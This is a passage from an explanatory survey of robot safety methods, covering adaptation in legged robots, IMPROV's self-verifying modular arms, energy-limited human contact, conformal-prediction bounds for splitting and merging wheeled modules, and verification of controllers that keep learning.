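Most of these experiments measure how well the robot moves once it has adapted, but a robot that needs three seconds to walk again may fall down the stairs in the first second. LocoFormer's average of 0.98 excludes the five seconds of practice, so a fall during that time would not lower the score.

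How much time a robot has to adapt depends on its body. In the simplified model of a two-legged robot used earlier for safety filters, the point where the robot has to place its foot moves away in proportion to exp(3.3t). An error of 1 cm grows to about 4 cm in 0.4 seconds and would exceed 30 m after 2.5 seconds, so the robot would fall long before then. An estimate that takes 0.4 seconds might arrive in time for such a robot, but an adaptation that takes 2 to 3 seconds helps only if the old gait keeps it upright until then. LocoFormer's two-legged robot without ankle motors failed on its first attempt. A robot with four or six legs has a better chance because it can often stand on the legs that still work.

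The methods do little to make this period safe. The search by Cully and colleagues is designed to find fast gaits, and it tests some whose outcome is uncertain because they provide the most information. In LocoFormer's training, a fall reduces reward but is not forbidden, and one that reveals something useful can lead to higher reward later. The metamachines have a self-righting policy, but it takes over only once the body has tilted by about 84 degrees, and then runs for 1.5 to 5 seconds.

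For a robot on four or more legs, a reasonable backup would be to stop and lower its body to the ground as soon as its movements differ from the controller's predictions. Engineers would have to check that manoeuvre with damaged legs too, and it would not protect a person standing underneath a heavy robot. They would also need to know how quickly the robot detects a change. For instance, a joint that has lost half its range behaves normally until the gait requires the missing half.

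### Checking an estimate or a hidden memory

Li and colleagues' network estimates physical quantities, so an engineer can put a known weight on the robot and check whether the estimated mass rises by the same amount. A monitor can raise an alarm when an estimate leaves the range used in training. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for using physical estimates on the real robot, although the network can also produce a compressed code that worked about as well in simulation.

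A safety filter could also use the estimates if their error has a known bound. Suppose the cart estimates that its loaded brakes can slow it at 0.8 m/s², and the estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s². The filter then uses 0.7 m/s² and, if the cart is moving at 4 m/s, starts braking 11.4 m from the wall. Li and colleagues report an average error, which would not be enough because a single large error could cause a crash.

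LocoFormer's memory contains information about the body. Liu and colleagues recorded the output of one layer while the network controlled four types of humanoid. The values were similar at first, but after five seconds they had formed a separate cluster for each type. This shows that the network distinguishes the bodies, but not whether it represents their mass correctly or detects a locked knee. A proof would also have to cover a far longer history than RMA's 2,100 numbers. At the same 42 numbers per step, 896 steps would amount to almost 38,000.

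It is hard to tell how using a description of the body affects performance, because the available comparisons disagree. In the LocoFormer simulations, a policy given an exact description averaged only 0.78, compared with LocoFormer's 0.96, but it also had a memory of about 1.3 seconds, compared with LocoFormer's 18. The two scored similarly on four-legged robots. Most of the gap came from machines such as the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, on which the policy with the description scored 0.07 and LocoFormer 0.87. In simulations by Li and colleagues, policies with estimated descriptions generally beat one that went straight from history to commands, but that policy used a much shorter history than LocoFormer does. Because each team gave the rival approach less memory than LocoFormer has, neither result settles which approach is better.

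A clearer drawback is that an explicit estimate can describe only the changes its designers listed. Li and colleagues' list does not include leg length. If someone put the robot on stilts, the network's estimate would have to represent the strange movements as a change in mass, torque or joint range, and the resulting numbers could look plausible.

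## IMPROV: a modular arm that checks its own motions

*Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, 2019) presents IMPROV, a set of modules for building industrial robot arms. Each module stores a description of itself, so IMPROV, unlike LocoFormer, doesn't have to infer from its movements what kind of body it is controlling. Once someone has assembled an arm, its control computer reads the modules' data, builds a model of the whole arm and generates a controller. Before every small step of the arm's motion, the computer uses the same model to check that the arm can stop before a nearby person could touch it.

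### From module data to a body model

IMPROV has joint modules, which contain motors, and link modules, which are rigid extensions. Althoff and colleagues took the mechanical parts of a commercial six-joint arm, the Schunk LWA 4P, switched off its built-in controllers and added link modules of their own. The data for each module describe its shape, mass distribution and, for joints, friction and motor inertia.

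Engineers usually describe a chain of joints with the Denavit–Hartenberg convention, in which they place a coordinate frame on each link using the common perpendicular between the joint axes at its ends. The choice of frame is ambiguous when the axes are parallel, because they have infinitely many common perpendiculars, and when they intersect, because the perpendicular has zero length and could point either way. An engineer can pick one, but a program that has to handle any assembly needs a rule for choosing.

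If the two axes intersect, IMPROV takes the frame's direction from their cross product. If they are parallel, it places the frame at the point where the link meets the next joint. If they lie on the same line, it also copies the previous frame's direction. Two extra numbers per link record where along each axis the link connects to its joints. For example, if a connection point is 12 cm along an axis from one frame and 5 cm from the start of the next perpendicular, the offset between the two is 7 cm.

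Masses are easier to combine. Suppose the moving half of a joint module has a mass of 2 kg, centred 0.1 m from the joint's axis, and someone attaches a 1 kg link module whose centre of mass is then 0.4 m from the axis. Together they have a mass of 3 kg, centred at

(2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4)/3 = 0.2 m.

When the arm is horizontal, gravity now exerts a torque of 5.9 N·m on the joint instead of 2.0. If we ignore each module's inertia about its own centre, the inertia about the joint rises from 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.02 + 1 × 0.4² = 0.18 kg·m², so the same acceleration takes nine times the torque. The program repeats this calculation for every module between two joints.

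The controller uses the model to cancel these differences. For a single joint with inertia I, it commands the torque

u = I(a + K₁e′ + K₂e) + friction + gravity,

where a is the planned acceleration, e is the gap between the planned and actual angles, and K₁ and K₂ are fixed gains. If the model is correct, the gap obeys e″ + K₁e′ + K₂e = 0. This equation contains no masses or lengths, so the error dies away in the same manner whichever modules the arm consists of.

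In tests on several assemblies, the model's predicted torques matched the measured ones well, and the tracking error hardly changed between assemblies. Althoff and colleagues compared this model-based control with ordinary controllers that ran separately in each joint without a model. The ordinary controllers worked satisfactorily on the first assembly but became much less accurate on others without retuning, and sometimes became unstable when the arm had more joints.

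Friction is harder to store in advance because it depends on the load on each joint, so one version of the controller adjusts its friction estimates during operation. This makes it an adaptive controller in the sense used for the X-15. When Althoff and colleagues started all the estimates at zero, the tracking error fell as the arm moved. This version has a stability proof, but its published update rule has no dead zone, projection or leakage to stop noise from shifting the estimates.

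### Where a person could be

Besides a model of the arm, the safety check needs to account for everything a nearby person might do, so the program computes a reachable set for each part of the person's body.

The simplest version assumes a maximum speed. If the measured position of a hand is accurate to within δ and the hand moves no faster than v, then after t seconds it is inside a ball of radius δ + vt around the measured position. The program calculates a ball like this for the elbow and another for the wrist, then encloses both in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) wide enough for the forearm. A second version assumes a maximum acceleration, and a third uses the fixed lengths of the bones and the limits of human joints. Each version's region contains every movement possible under its own limits, so the robot arm is safe if its path avoids at least one of the three regions.

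Testing capsules for overlap is quick. The calculations typically took 4 microseconds with the simpler regions and 124 with the joint-based ones, not counting sensor delays. Althoff and colleagues found it practical to repeat the check 500 times a second.

### A verified stop for every step

The system guarantees that the robot is at rest before a person touches it, though people can still walk into the stationary arm. The proof is by induction over short time steps.

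In the base case, the robot starts at rest. Before it moves, the program plans the first step and a fail-safe stop that would begin at the end of that step. The robot moves only if neither the step nor the stop enters the region that a person could occupy by then.

For the inductive step, suppose the program has already verified the robot's current step and a stop that can follow it. While the robot carries out that step, the program plans the next step and a new stop to follow it. If the program can verify both in time, the robot takes the next step and again has a verified stop available. If not, the robot follows the earlier stop.

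The earlier stop is still safe even if the person has moved, because the program checked it against everywhere the person could reach before the robot stopped. A standstill is the arm's backup safe set, as the completed turn is in the X-62A's safety filter. If the computer that plans new motions fails, the arm carries out the stop it already has.

If the next step and the stop together take 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at up to 2 m/s can travel 0.6 m in that time, so the arm's path has to stay more than 0.6 m plus the measurement error away from the hand. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to people. During a stop, the program keeps searching for a safe way to resume the original motion. In practice, the arm slows down as a hand approaches, settles at a speed the program can verify as safe, and stops completely only when the hand is very close.

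### The user study

Althoff and colleagues tested whether this saves time compared with a fixed safety zone. Thirty people aged 22 to 30 assembled a jigsaw puzzle on a table next to the robot and fetched the pieces from inside its workspace. Each person did this 12 times, in three sessions over up to eight days. The robot checked its own motions for a randomly chosen group, while for the others it stopped whenever any part of the person entered a box around its workspace. The participants didn't know which group they were in.

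The robot's median idle time was 36% lower with the online check. Participants took about the same time to finish the puzzle in both groups. The robot kept the same modules throughout, so the study measured the benefit of the online check, not of reassembly.

Both groups' safety rules assumed that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial standard. This makes the comparison fair, but real people can move faster. When Althoff and colleagues compared their model with recorded human motion, they needed a speed limit of 14 m/s to enclose all of it. In the example above, the hand could then travel 4.2 m instead of 0.6 m. Their acceleration limit for arms, 50 m/s², would reduce this to 2.25 m for a hand that starts at rest, still almost four times the original distance. It is unclear how much of this speed ordinary work requires, because the main paper says the analysis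 left out sports, dance and acrobatics, while its supplement says it considered them. The claim that the robot saved time "without compromising on safety" therefore holds relative to the standard, but the study doesn't show how much of the 36% would remain with wider regions.

### What the guarantee assumes

Besides the bound on human motion, the proof assumes that the module data are correct. If a 30 cm extension stores the data for a 20 cm one, the gripper may be 10 cm from where the model places it. A module with a worn motor still stores its original values, and *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) addresses such hidden faults. The proof also assumes that the arm can brake as planned, so a heavy load missing from the model could invalidate the proof, as the crates did for the cart.

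The sensors have to detect everyone. In the experiments, six infrared cameras tracked clusters of reflective markers on the person's body, so the calculation would leave out a visitor without markers. The tracking software also had no guaranteed response time. Althoff and colleagues allowed for a total delay of 10 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 2 cm.

The model treats connected modules as one rigid body. The team designed its link modules to withstand any load that the motors could produce, but the stored data would not reveal a badly fastened connector. The method covers serial arms, in which each part attaches to the one before. Robots with several limbs joined to the same platform would need an extension of the method.

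Althoff and colleagues argue that an agency could certify the verification software once instead of certifying every new arm. That would remove one of the main obstacles to using modular robots in factories. The agency would still have to trust the software, the module data and the sensors. The team suggests checking the software with a theorem prover.

### Checks before assembly

Other tools check a modular robot before anyone builds it. *Computer-Aided Compositional Design and Verification for Modular Robots* (Tosun, Jing and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that lets users combine existing designs and their movements, for example by putting a gripper on a four-legged walker. The program then checks for joints that receive two commands at once, parts that would collide with each other, poses in which the robot would tip over, and forces too great for the motors or connectors.

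Connectors can be the weakest part of a modular robot. *Accomplishing High-Level Tasks with Modular Robots* (Jing, Tosun and colleagues, 2017) describes SMORES-EP modules, which are 8 cm cubes held together by magnets. A connection can carry a bending load of 1.8 N·m, enough for a horizontal row of about three modules. A design tool can detect in advance that a fourth would break the row apart.

These checks cover some of IMPROV's assumptions, such as the strength of connections, but they cannot predict where a person will be when the robot moves, so a factory would need both kinds of check. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026) criticises earlier verification work for not considering hardware, software, actions and surroundings together.

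Design tools can also choose the modules. Mayer and Althoff (2025), in *Holistic Optimization of Modular Robots*, start from a 3D scan of the workplace and search for the modules, base position and motion that finish a task fastest. They successfully deployed the resulting robot in nine of ten real trials, each in less than an hour. The surroundings were static, so the trials did not test whether people would be protected. According to Althoff's overview, *Ensuring Flexibility and Safety through Self-Programming Modular Robots*, the start-up RobCo, from the same research group, is developing self-programming modular arms commercially.

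### Supervising a learned controller

The inductive proof does not depend on how the robot chooses its next step, so the planner can be a neural network, as with the X-62A's filter. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used the same check to supervise a learning policy on a simulated six-joint modular arm. The policy chose a new target for the joints every 0.2 seconds, and the program checked the motion towards it every 4 milliseconds.

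In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions while a simulated person worked at the same table. The check reduced dangerous collisions from about 20% of attempts to none, and the arm reached the target in about 65% of attempts with or without it. In another experiment, the person blocked the shortest path. Without the check, the policy still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to get around the person. With the check, it learned to do so because collisions no longer cut its attempts short.

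The proof rules out dangerous collisions when its assumptions hold, and they held in the simulation, so the absence of such collisions is mainly evidence that the software worked as intended. All the human motion came from one recording, with small changes in position and timing. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later extended the method to any robot that can always reach a state where it can stay safe.

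### Allowing gentle contact

Stopping before every possible contact wastes time when a light touch would do no harm. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) therefore limit the robot's kinetic energy at contact instead of requiring it to be at rest. Their program, SARA shield, also checks whether the robot could trap part of the body against a table or between two of its own links. A trapped hand can't move away, so the limit is much lower. For a tool with a sharp edge, it is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if not. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, as in one of the team's collision tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.1 and 0.42 m/s.

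To compare safety rules, the team recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary robot, then simulated how far the robot would have got through its own work under each rule. These are the averages for a blunt tool:

| Rule | Work completed, relative to no restrictions | Provably safe under the team's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone enters a fixed zone | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
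| Stop before any possible contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit energy as if every contact could trap the person | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping before contact. The arm also struck a force-measuring device with four tool shapes, at settings for five parts of the body, and never exceeded the limits. But the new guarantee also assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact and that the energy limits are right. Some of these limits are based on the assumption that human skin resembles animal dew claws.

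### From markers to cameras

Reflective markers are impractical in most workplaces. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cameras and a neural network to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction then puts a sphere around each predicted position. These regions have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions based on a maximum speed of 2 m/s, so the robot has to stop less often.

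The guarantee is now statistical. With 99.999% confidence, the rate of dangerous failures is at most 0.95 per million hours, just below the limit of one per million hours that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. At least one joint left its predicted region in about 1.3% of predictions, so the rate is low only if these errors rarely coincide with a collision. To estimate how often they do, the team replayed 436 failed predictions at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot and found four dangerous contacts.

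This evidence is weaker than the number of placements makes it look, because all the test motions came from one person and the team removed movements faster than 2 m/s. Testing more placements would not show how other people move. The team also acknowledges that the failure rate alone is not enough for certification, because the system has no redundant hardware to take over if a component fails.

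Other recent filters each lack part of IMPROV's guarantee. *X-Safe* (2026) can move from one robot arm to another without retraining, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only when the surroundings barely move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) protects large pretrained policies that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into arm movements. An AI model identifies the hazard, and a detector and depth data locate it. The filter is useful but does not prevent every collision. In simulation, it reduced collisions from 65.6% of trials without protection to 27.3%.

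## Robots that split and merge: predicting what an untried configuration can do

IMPROV relies on stored module data, which don't change when a motor wears out. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Liam Bray and Nicholas Cheng, November 2026) estimates the modules' present condition instead. The robots are wheeled platforms that dock to form a larger vehicle and later separate. A program uses data from a 12-second test drive to predict how well the robots would move in every smaller vehicle they could split into and every larger one they could form with another team. The predictions have a statistical guarantee, but all the evidence so far comes from simulation.

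### How healthy modules hide a weak wheel

Each module is a 24 cm square that weighs 12.8 kg and can dock on all four sides. It has four mecanum wheels, which have small rollers set at 45 degrees around their rims. By varying the speed of each wheel, the module can drive forwards, sideways or diagonally, or turn on the spot. Bray and Cheng use "configuration" to mean any connected group of modules that moves as one robot.

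Each wheel has a controller that keeps it at the commanded speed by adjusting the duty, the share of the available voltage applied to the motor. Suppose a bad connection lets only half of that voltage reach one wheel's motor. If a diagonal move requires a duty of 0.86 on a healthy wheel, the weak wheel needs 1.72. The duty can't exceed 1, so the weak wheel turns more slowly than commanded.

A six-module vehicle with one weak wheel still achieves 99.6% of the commanded motion, because the healthy wheels drag the weak one along. A two-module vehicle achieves 98.5%, but the faulty module alone achieves only 87.1%. Before the split, the fault is hard to notice from the vehicle's motion alone. The test drive therefore also records the speed and duty of every wheel, because a weak wheel needs an unusually high duty.

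Refusing to use any faulty module would be wasteful, because the module with the weak wheel could do every job in the experiments. These jobs require 60%, 70% or 80% of the motion that a fault-free configuration of the same shape would achieve, a ratio that Bray and Cheng call capability.

### Observed and extrapolated answers

To predict what a wheel will do in a new configuration, the program needs a motor model. The standard one is a straight line. A motor's torque is highest at standstill and falls steadily to zero at the no-load speed, the fastest the motor can turn with nothing to drive. Halving the voltage halves both the highest torque and the no-load speed. The duty that a wheel needs is then

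u = κa + νb,

where a is the torque it has to deliver and b its speed, each as a fraction of a standard motor's maximum. The constants κ and ν describe the individual wheel. Both are 1 for a standard motor and 2 for one that receives half the voltage. The wheel keeps its commanded speed as long as u is at most 1.

The test drive barely loads the wheels, so a is close to zero and the recordings determine ν but barely constrain κ. For example, if a wheel needs a duty of 0.66 to reach 0.61 of no-load speed, ν is about 1.08. The straight line then predicts a top speed of 1/ν, or about 0.92 of no-load speed.

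Bray and Cheng show how such a prediction can fail. During the test drive, one wheel runs at up to 0.67 of no-load speed. After a split, the smaller vehicle needs 0.61 from this wheel to drive forwards, and the test drive has already shown that the wheel can go that fast. A diagonal move needs 0.86, which the wheel has never reached, so the answer is extrapolated from the motor model. The fitted line predicts a maximum of 0.92, but the wheel actually reaches only 0.77 because this motor's limit drops below the straight line at high speed. A program that relied on the line would approve the diagonal move, and the vehicle would fall short. Real motors can have such a "knee", for instance when their electronics limit the current.

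In general, a prediction counts as observed if, during the test drive, every wheel kept its commanded speed while turning at least as fast and delivering at least as much torque as the new configuration requires, and as extrapolated otherwise. Driving forwards, backwards or sideways takes the same wheel speeds as the test drive, but a diagonal move uses only half the wheels, at 1.4 times that speed. Small vehicles also turn on the spot faster than the large one they came from, so their outer wheels may have to run faster than they did in the test. For the parts of a four-module vehicle, 53% of the predictions are extrapolated, and for the parts of a sixteen-module vehicle, 59% are. A further 8.8-second test, at 0.45 m/s instead of 0.30 m/s, covers the diagonal moves and leaves 17% extrapolated, all of them turns.

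These shares come from a calculation of wheel speeds alone. A module carrying a payload by itself may also need more torque than it delivered in the test drive, so the shares may overstate how well even a forward move has been tested.

### From a test drive to a lower bound

A neural network trained on simulated test drives first estimates the probability that each wheel is healthy, weak, coasting or braked. The program draws 16 random samples of wheel conditions from these probabilities. For each sample, it builds every possible configuration in a simulator and drives it in ten directions. The median of a configuration's 16 results is the prediction, and the gap between the median and the lowest results is the spread.

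Both the network and the simulator make errors, so the program subtracts a safety margin. It sets the margin using conformal prediction, the method that bounded the racing car's position errors. The method requires calibration episodes, which are past cases where the right answer is known.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a rule for choosing the margin from n prediction errors and an acceptable error rate α. The margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 calibration episodes, each with one prediction error, and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error.

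The rule works because a new episode's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, as long as the new episode comes from the same source. The new error exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. The bounds are equally reliable however good or bad the predictions are, but poor predictions produce a large margin, which makes the bounds less useful.

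Bray and Cheng measure each error in units of the spread, so the program subtracts more from uncertain predictions. If it predicts a capability of 0.85 with a spread of 0.04 and the margin is 1.5, the lower bound is 0.85 − 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.79. The program certifies the configuration for a job that requires 0.7 but not for one that requires 0.8. Because the prediction exceeds 0.8, a further test might settle whether the configuration can do the second job.

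### One margin for every candidate

Bray and Cheng define an episode as one test drive and every decision that depends on it. An average episode involves about 20 configurations in ten directions, or 200 lower bounds. If each bound had a 10% chance of being too high, the robot could not rely on all of them together. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, with enough calibration data, the chance that m independent predictions all stay within their bounds approaches (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the chance of error for each prediction. For 200 predictions at 90% each, that is less than one in a billion. The bounds in an episode are not independent, because they concern the same modules, but at least one would still almost always be wrong.

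The errors matter more when the robot picks the configuration that looks best, because each unsuitable configuration has its own chance of passing by luck, like the candidate policies in the repeated statistical checks of walking robots. If ten configurations are all just short of what the job requires and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the robot will choose a wrongly certified one 65% of the time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains that estimates tend to be too optimistic when the same data are used both to select the winners and to estimate how good they are.

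Bray and Cheng avoid the problem by recording only one error per calibration episode, the largest overestimate among all its configurations and directions. The resulting margin covers the worst overestimate in at least 90% of new episodes, on average. Whenever it does, every bound in the episode is correct, so the robot can use any selection rule. Dividing the allowed 10% failure rate among 200 separate bounds instead would leave 0.05% for each and require at least 1,999 calibration cases.

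The guarantee is still an average over episodes. In the simulations, 10% of the vehicles had three faulty wheels, so a 10% error rate would allow the bound to be too high for all of them, as long as it was not too high for any other vehicle. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a car with four independently driven and steered wheels. They predict how far the car will stray from its planned path when motors or steering fail, using a form of conformal prediction designed to keep the error rate within its limit for each group of cases separately.

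This would be harder with the modules, since the robot would have to group episodes by an estimate of how many wheels are faulty. Small groups also give crude margins. Of 100 calibration episodes, only about ten would have three faulty wheels, and the margin for that group would be the largest of their errors.

### Results of the preregistered simulation

Bray and Cheng fixed their analysis plan and pass marks before seeing any test results. They then simulated 1,050 episodes with vehicles of up to six modules. In ten episodes (0.95%, against a limit of 10%), the program made an unsafe commitment, meaning that it certified a configuration for a job the configuration could not do.

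The guarantee is stricter than that, because it counts every bound that is too high, even if no decision depends on it. At least one bound was too high in 12.5% of episodes, slightly above the 10% limit. Chance could explain the difference, because the 10% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and with only 100 calibration episodes the rate for any one set varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which would typically keep the rate between 8% and 12%. Bray and Cheng also report that their calibration episodes did not come from the set they had planned to use.

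The hardest test of a method's usefulness is a faulty module left alone after a split, with no healthy neighbours to help it. For decisions about such modules, the table shows how often each method certified them.

| Method | When the module could do the job | When it could not |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 72.8% | 0.12% |
| CapXfer | 51.8% | 0.99% |
| Fit each wheel's voltage and apply the straight-line model | 50.3% | 1.62% |
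| Refuse any configuration with a detected fault | 20.9% | 0.99% |
| Reuse the result of the docked vehicle | 0% | 0% |

CapXfer, the best earlier method, is also by Bray and Cheng. The new method was more useful and safer, although the comparison is not quite equal because the other methods ran on only 210 episodes. In a second comparison, with every method adjusted to certify about 1% of incapable configurations, the new method had a larger lead of 38.5 percentage points. But after the adjustment it certified 2.9% of the incapable lone modules, while CapXfer certified 0.8%, so part of that lead came from looser certification.

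When two teams merge, the modules of the new vehicle may never have been docked together. The program estimates the condition of each team's modules from that team's own test drive, then assembles the merged vehicle in the simulator. In a separate study, it certified 90.8% of the merges that could do the job. At least one bound was too high for 0.41% of team pairs in the main simulator, and for 2.87% in a second simulator with flexible docks and shifting loads. Assembling the vehicle from its parts caused few errors. When the program had the true condition of every module, its decisions differed from the correct ones in at most 0.13% of cases.

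The 90.8% deserves less confidence than the results for single teams. In this study the program was given all the modules' properties except their faults, which it had to work out. Bray and Cheng also fitted the margin to earlier merges, again aiming for a 1% rate of unsafe certification, so the guarantee described above doesn't apply to this figure.

A further test used vehicles with nine or ten modules, larger than any in the training data. Only 1.7% of episodes had an unsafe commitment, but the share of correct bounds among the difficult cases fell to 81.2%, below the pass mark of 85%.

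### When the motor model is wrong

Bray and Cheng tested the effect of a wrong motor model by giving the simulated motors increasingly severe knees. They used a simplified program that applied the straight-line model and already had the correct list of faulty wheels. Without a safety margin, the program made an unsafe commitment in 0.61% of episodes when the motors followed the straight line, and in 34.5% with the most severe knee. In the latter case, it certified 97.1% of the incapable configurations for which it extrapolated an answer, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

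With a safety margin calibrated on straight-line motors, the same program made an unsafe commitment in only 1.2% of episodes. Bray and Cheng conclude that calibration keeps the predictions safe when the motor model is wrong. However, their appendix reports that this version also certified few of the configurations that could do the job, even in directions the test drive had covered, and they suspect they built it incorrectly. The low rate of unsafe commitments may therefore reflect how little the program certified. Theory also gives no reason to expect the guarantee to hold, since motors with a knee do not come from the same source as the calibration episodes. Bray and Cheng have not yet tested their full method on such motors but are running a second study that will.

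An extra test may be a better remedy, because it can replace an extrapolation with an observation. In an exploratory study, the robot ran the 8.8-second test only when the expected benefit outweighed the time it took. It completed 93.1% of the jobs that a robot with perfect information would have done, compared with 82.7% without extra tests and 93.4% when it always ran the test. It spent an average of 1.7 seconds on extra testing. These figures come from an idealised simulator that ignores inertia.

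### What simulation cannot settle

Bray and Cheng can calculate the errors in their calibration episodes because the simulator gives the true capability of every configuration. They based their main simulator on recordings from six real modules, but they have not yet compared its predictions with real splits or merges. If errors are larger on real modules than in the simulator, the margin will be too small.

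This has happened with other robots. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) used conformal prediction to compute, from camera images, regions meant to contain a spacecraft's true position and orientation 90% of the time. They calibrated on computer-generated images and tested on photographs of a physical model. The regions contained the true answer for only 80.4% of the photographs in diffuse light and 66.0% in direct light. The method returned a plausible region that did not contain the true answer for 8.0% of the photographs in diffuse light and 18.1% in direct light. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports a larger shortfall on the same benchmark. One network's 90% regions contained the true orientation for only 9% to 27% of the photographs.

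Chenni and colleagues also give a formula for how much coverage could be lost. Coverage is at least 1 − α − d, where d is the largest difference between the probability of any set of errors in simulation and its probability in reality. If d is 0.2, a 90% guarantee could fall to 70%. Measuring d requires real cases with known answers, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

These losses don't predict how well the modules will perform, because wheels on a flat floor may be easier to simulate than sunlight on a spacecraft. But even simple mechanisms differ from their models. In *RhoMorph*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the measured end position of a chain of folding modules with the position calculated from the modules' geometry. The typical error was about 5 mm in one direction and 15 mm in the other, which they attribute to friction with the ground.

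Calibrating on real vehicles would be slow. Each episode requires assembling about 20 configurations and driving each one for 3 seconds in each of ten directions, which adds up to about ten minutes of driving. A hundred episodes would take almost 17 hours of driving and about 2,000 assemblies. The episodes would also need to cover varied modules and faults, because a hundred episodes with the same six modules would not represent a fleet. As the modules wore out, the calibration would become outdated and someone would have to repeat it.

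### Controlling a new assembly without a certificate

*Morphogenetic Assembly and Adaptive Control for Heterogeneous Modular Robots* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making a new body move. In the simulations, a builder robot with two feet and a claw assembles 12 cm cubes into walking or wheeled robots. Some cubes are rigid, while others contain a motorised joint or a retractable wheel. The builder can also merge two robots or split one apart.

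Once the new robot is complete, a program converts the plan of its modules into a simulation model. The controller uses this model to simulate many random variations of a planned sequence of motor commands, and weights each in proportion to exp(−S/λ), where S is its cost and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a sequence with a cost of 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a cost of 3. The controller averages the sequences using these weights, then repeats the process with progressively smaller variations, so it searches widely at first and then refines the result. It carries out only the first command before planning again from the robot's new state.

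The controller needs no retraining for a new body. On a simulated four-legged robot, it updated 50 times a second and closely tracked a target speed of 0.8 m/s. A standard version without the shrinking variations updated only about three times a second and never quite reached that speed.

In *Morphogenetic Assembly*, Meng and colleagues give no certificate, bound on prediction error or failure rate for new assemblies, and they leave tests on real hardware to future work. An engineer could run the controller in simulation before assembly to see whether a design can do a job, but the result would have no safety margin. The simulation model comes from the assembly plan, so it would not include a fault such as a motor that had lost half its voltage. Replanning from the robot's actual state could correct some of the resulting error, but only after the robot had been built and started to move.

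In principle, a robot could choose a configuration with Bray and Cheng's method and drive it with this controller. The method would then need recalibrating with this controller, because Bray and Cheng define capability by how well a configuration moves under the wheel controllers they simulated.

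## SafeAdapt and Neural Barriers: bounding controllers that keep learning

Each update to a controller that keeps learning changes its weights, so anything engineers proved or measured before delivery applies to weights the robot no longer uses. Engineers can verify each new set of weights before the robot uses it. They can also work out in advance how far the weights may change and keep learning within that limit, as SafeAdapt (April 2026) does. Or they can let the weights change freely and put a safety filter between the controller and the motors, as in Neural Barriers (October 2026), whose filter also learns.

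### Verifying every update again

Most programs that verify neural networks start from scratch after any change to the weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a program that reuses the earlier proof. IVAN stores the proof's splits of units or input ranges as a tree. After an update, it starts with the splits that helped last time and drops those that didn't. On average, it verified updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch, and updated image classifiers 2.4 times as fast.

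A 3.8-fold speedup cuts a two-minute proof to about half a minute. That is fast enough for a network that engineers retrain every month, but the learned model inside Neural Barriers changes twice a second. The robot also has to keep using its old weights until the proof finishes, and it can't use the new ones if the proof fails.

One method in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) computes the reachable set of a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. The result stays valid while every weight remains inside its interval, so a new computation is needed only when an update moves a weight outside its interval.

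### Keeping the weights inside a verified box

The cart can illustrate this with a single weight. Suppose its controller chooses every 0.1 seconds and brakes whenever the distance to the wall is at most w times the speed. The envelope used earlier for the unloaded cart requires braking at distances up to v²/2 + 0.1v, so w has to be at least v/2 + 0.1. For speeds up to 4 m/s, any w of 2.1 or more is safe. If w starts at 2.5, engineers can let later learning move it anywhere between 2.1 and 2.9. When an update proposes 1.9, the program sets w to 2.1 instead. (Values above 2.9 would be safe too, but SafeAdapt uses intervals centred on the starting weights.)

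*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for networks with thousands of weights. The method starts with a policy that is already safe on its original task and an engineer's rule for which actions are unsafe in which states. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. A program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the actions that are safe there. The list doesn't depend on which states the policy visits, so it stays complete when the policy's behavior changes.

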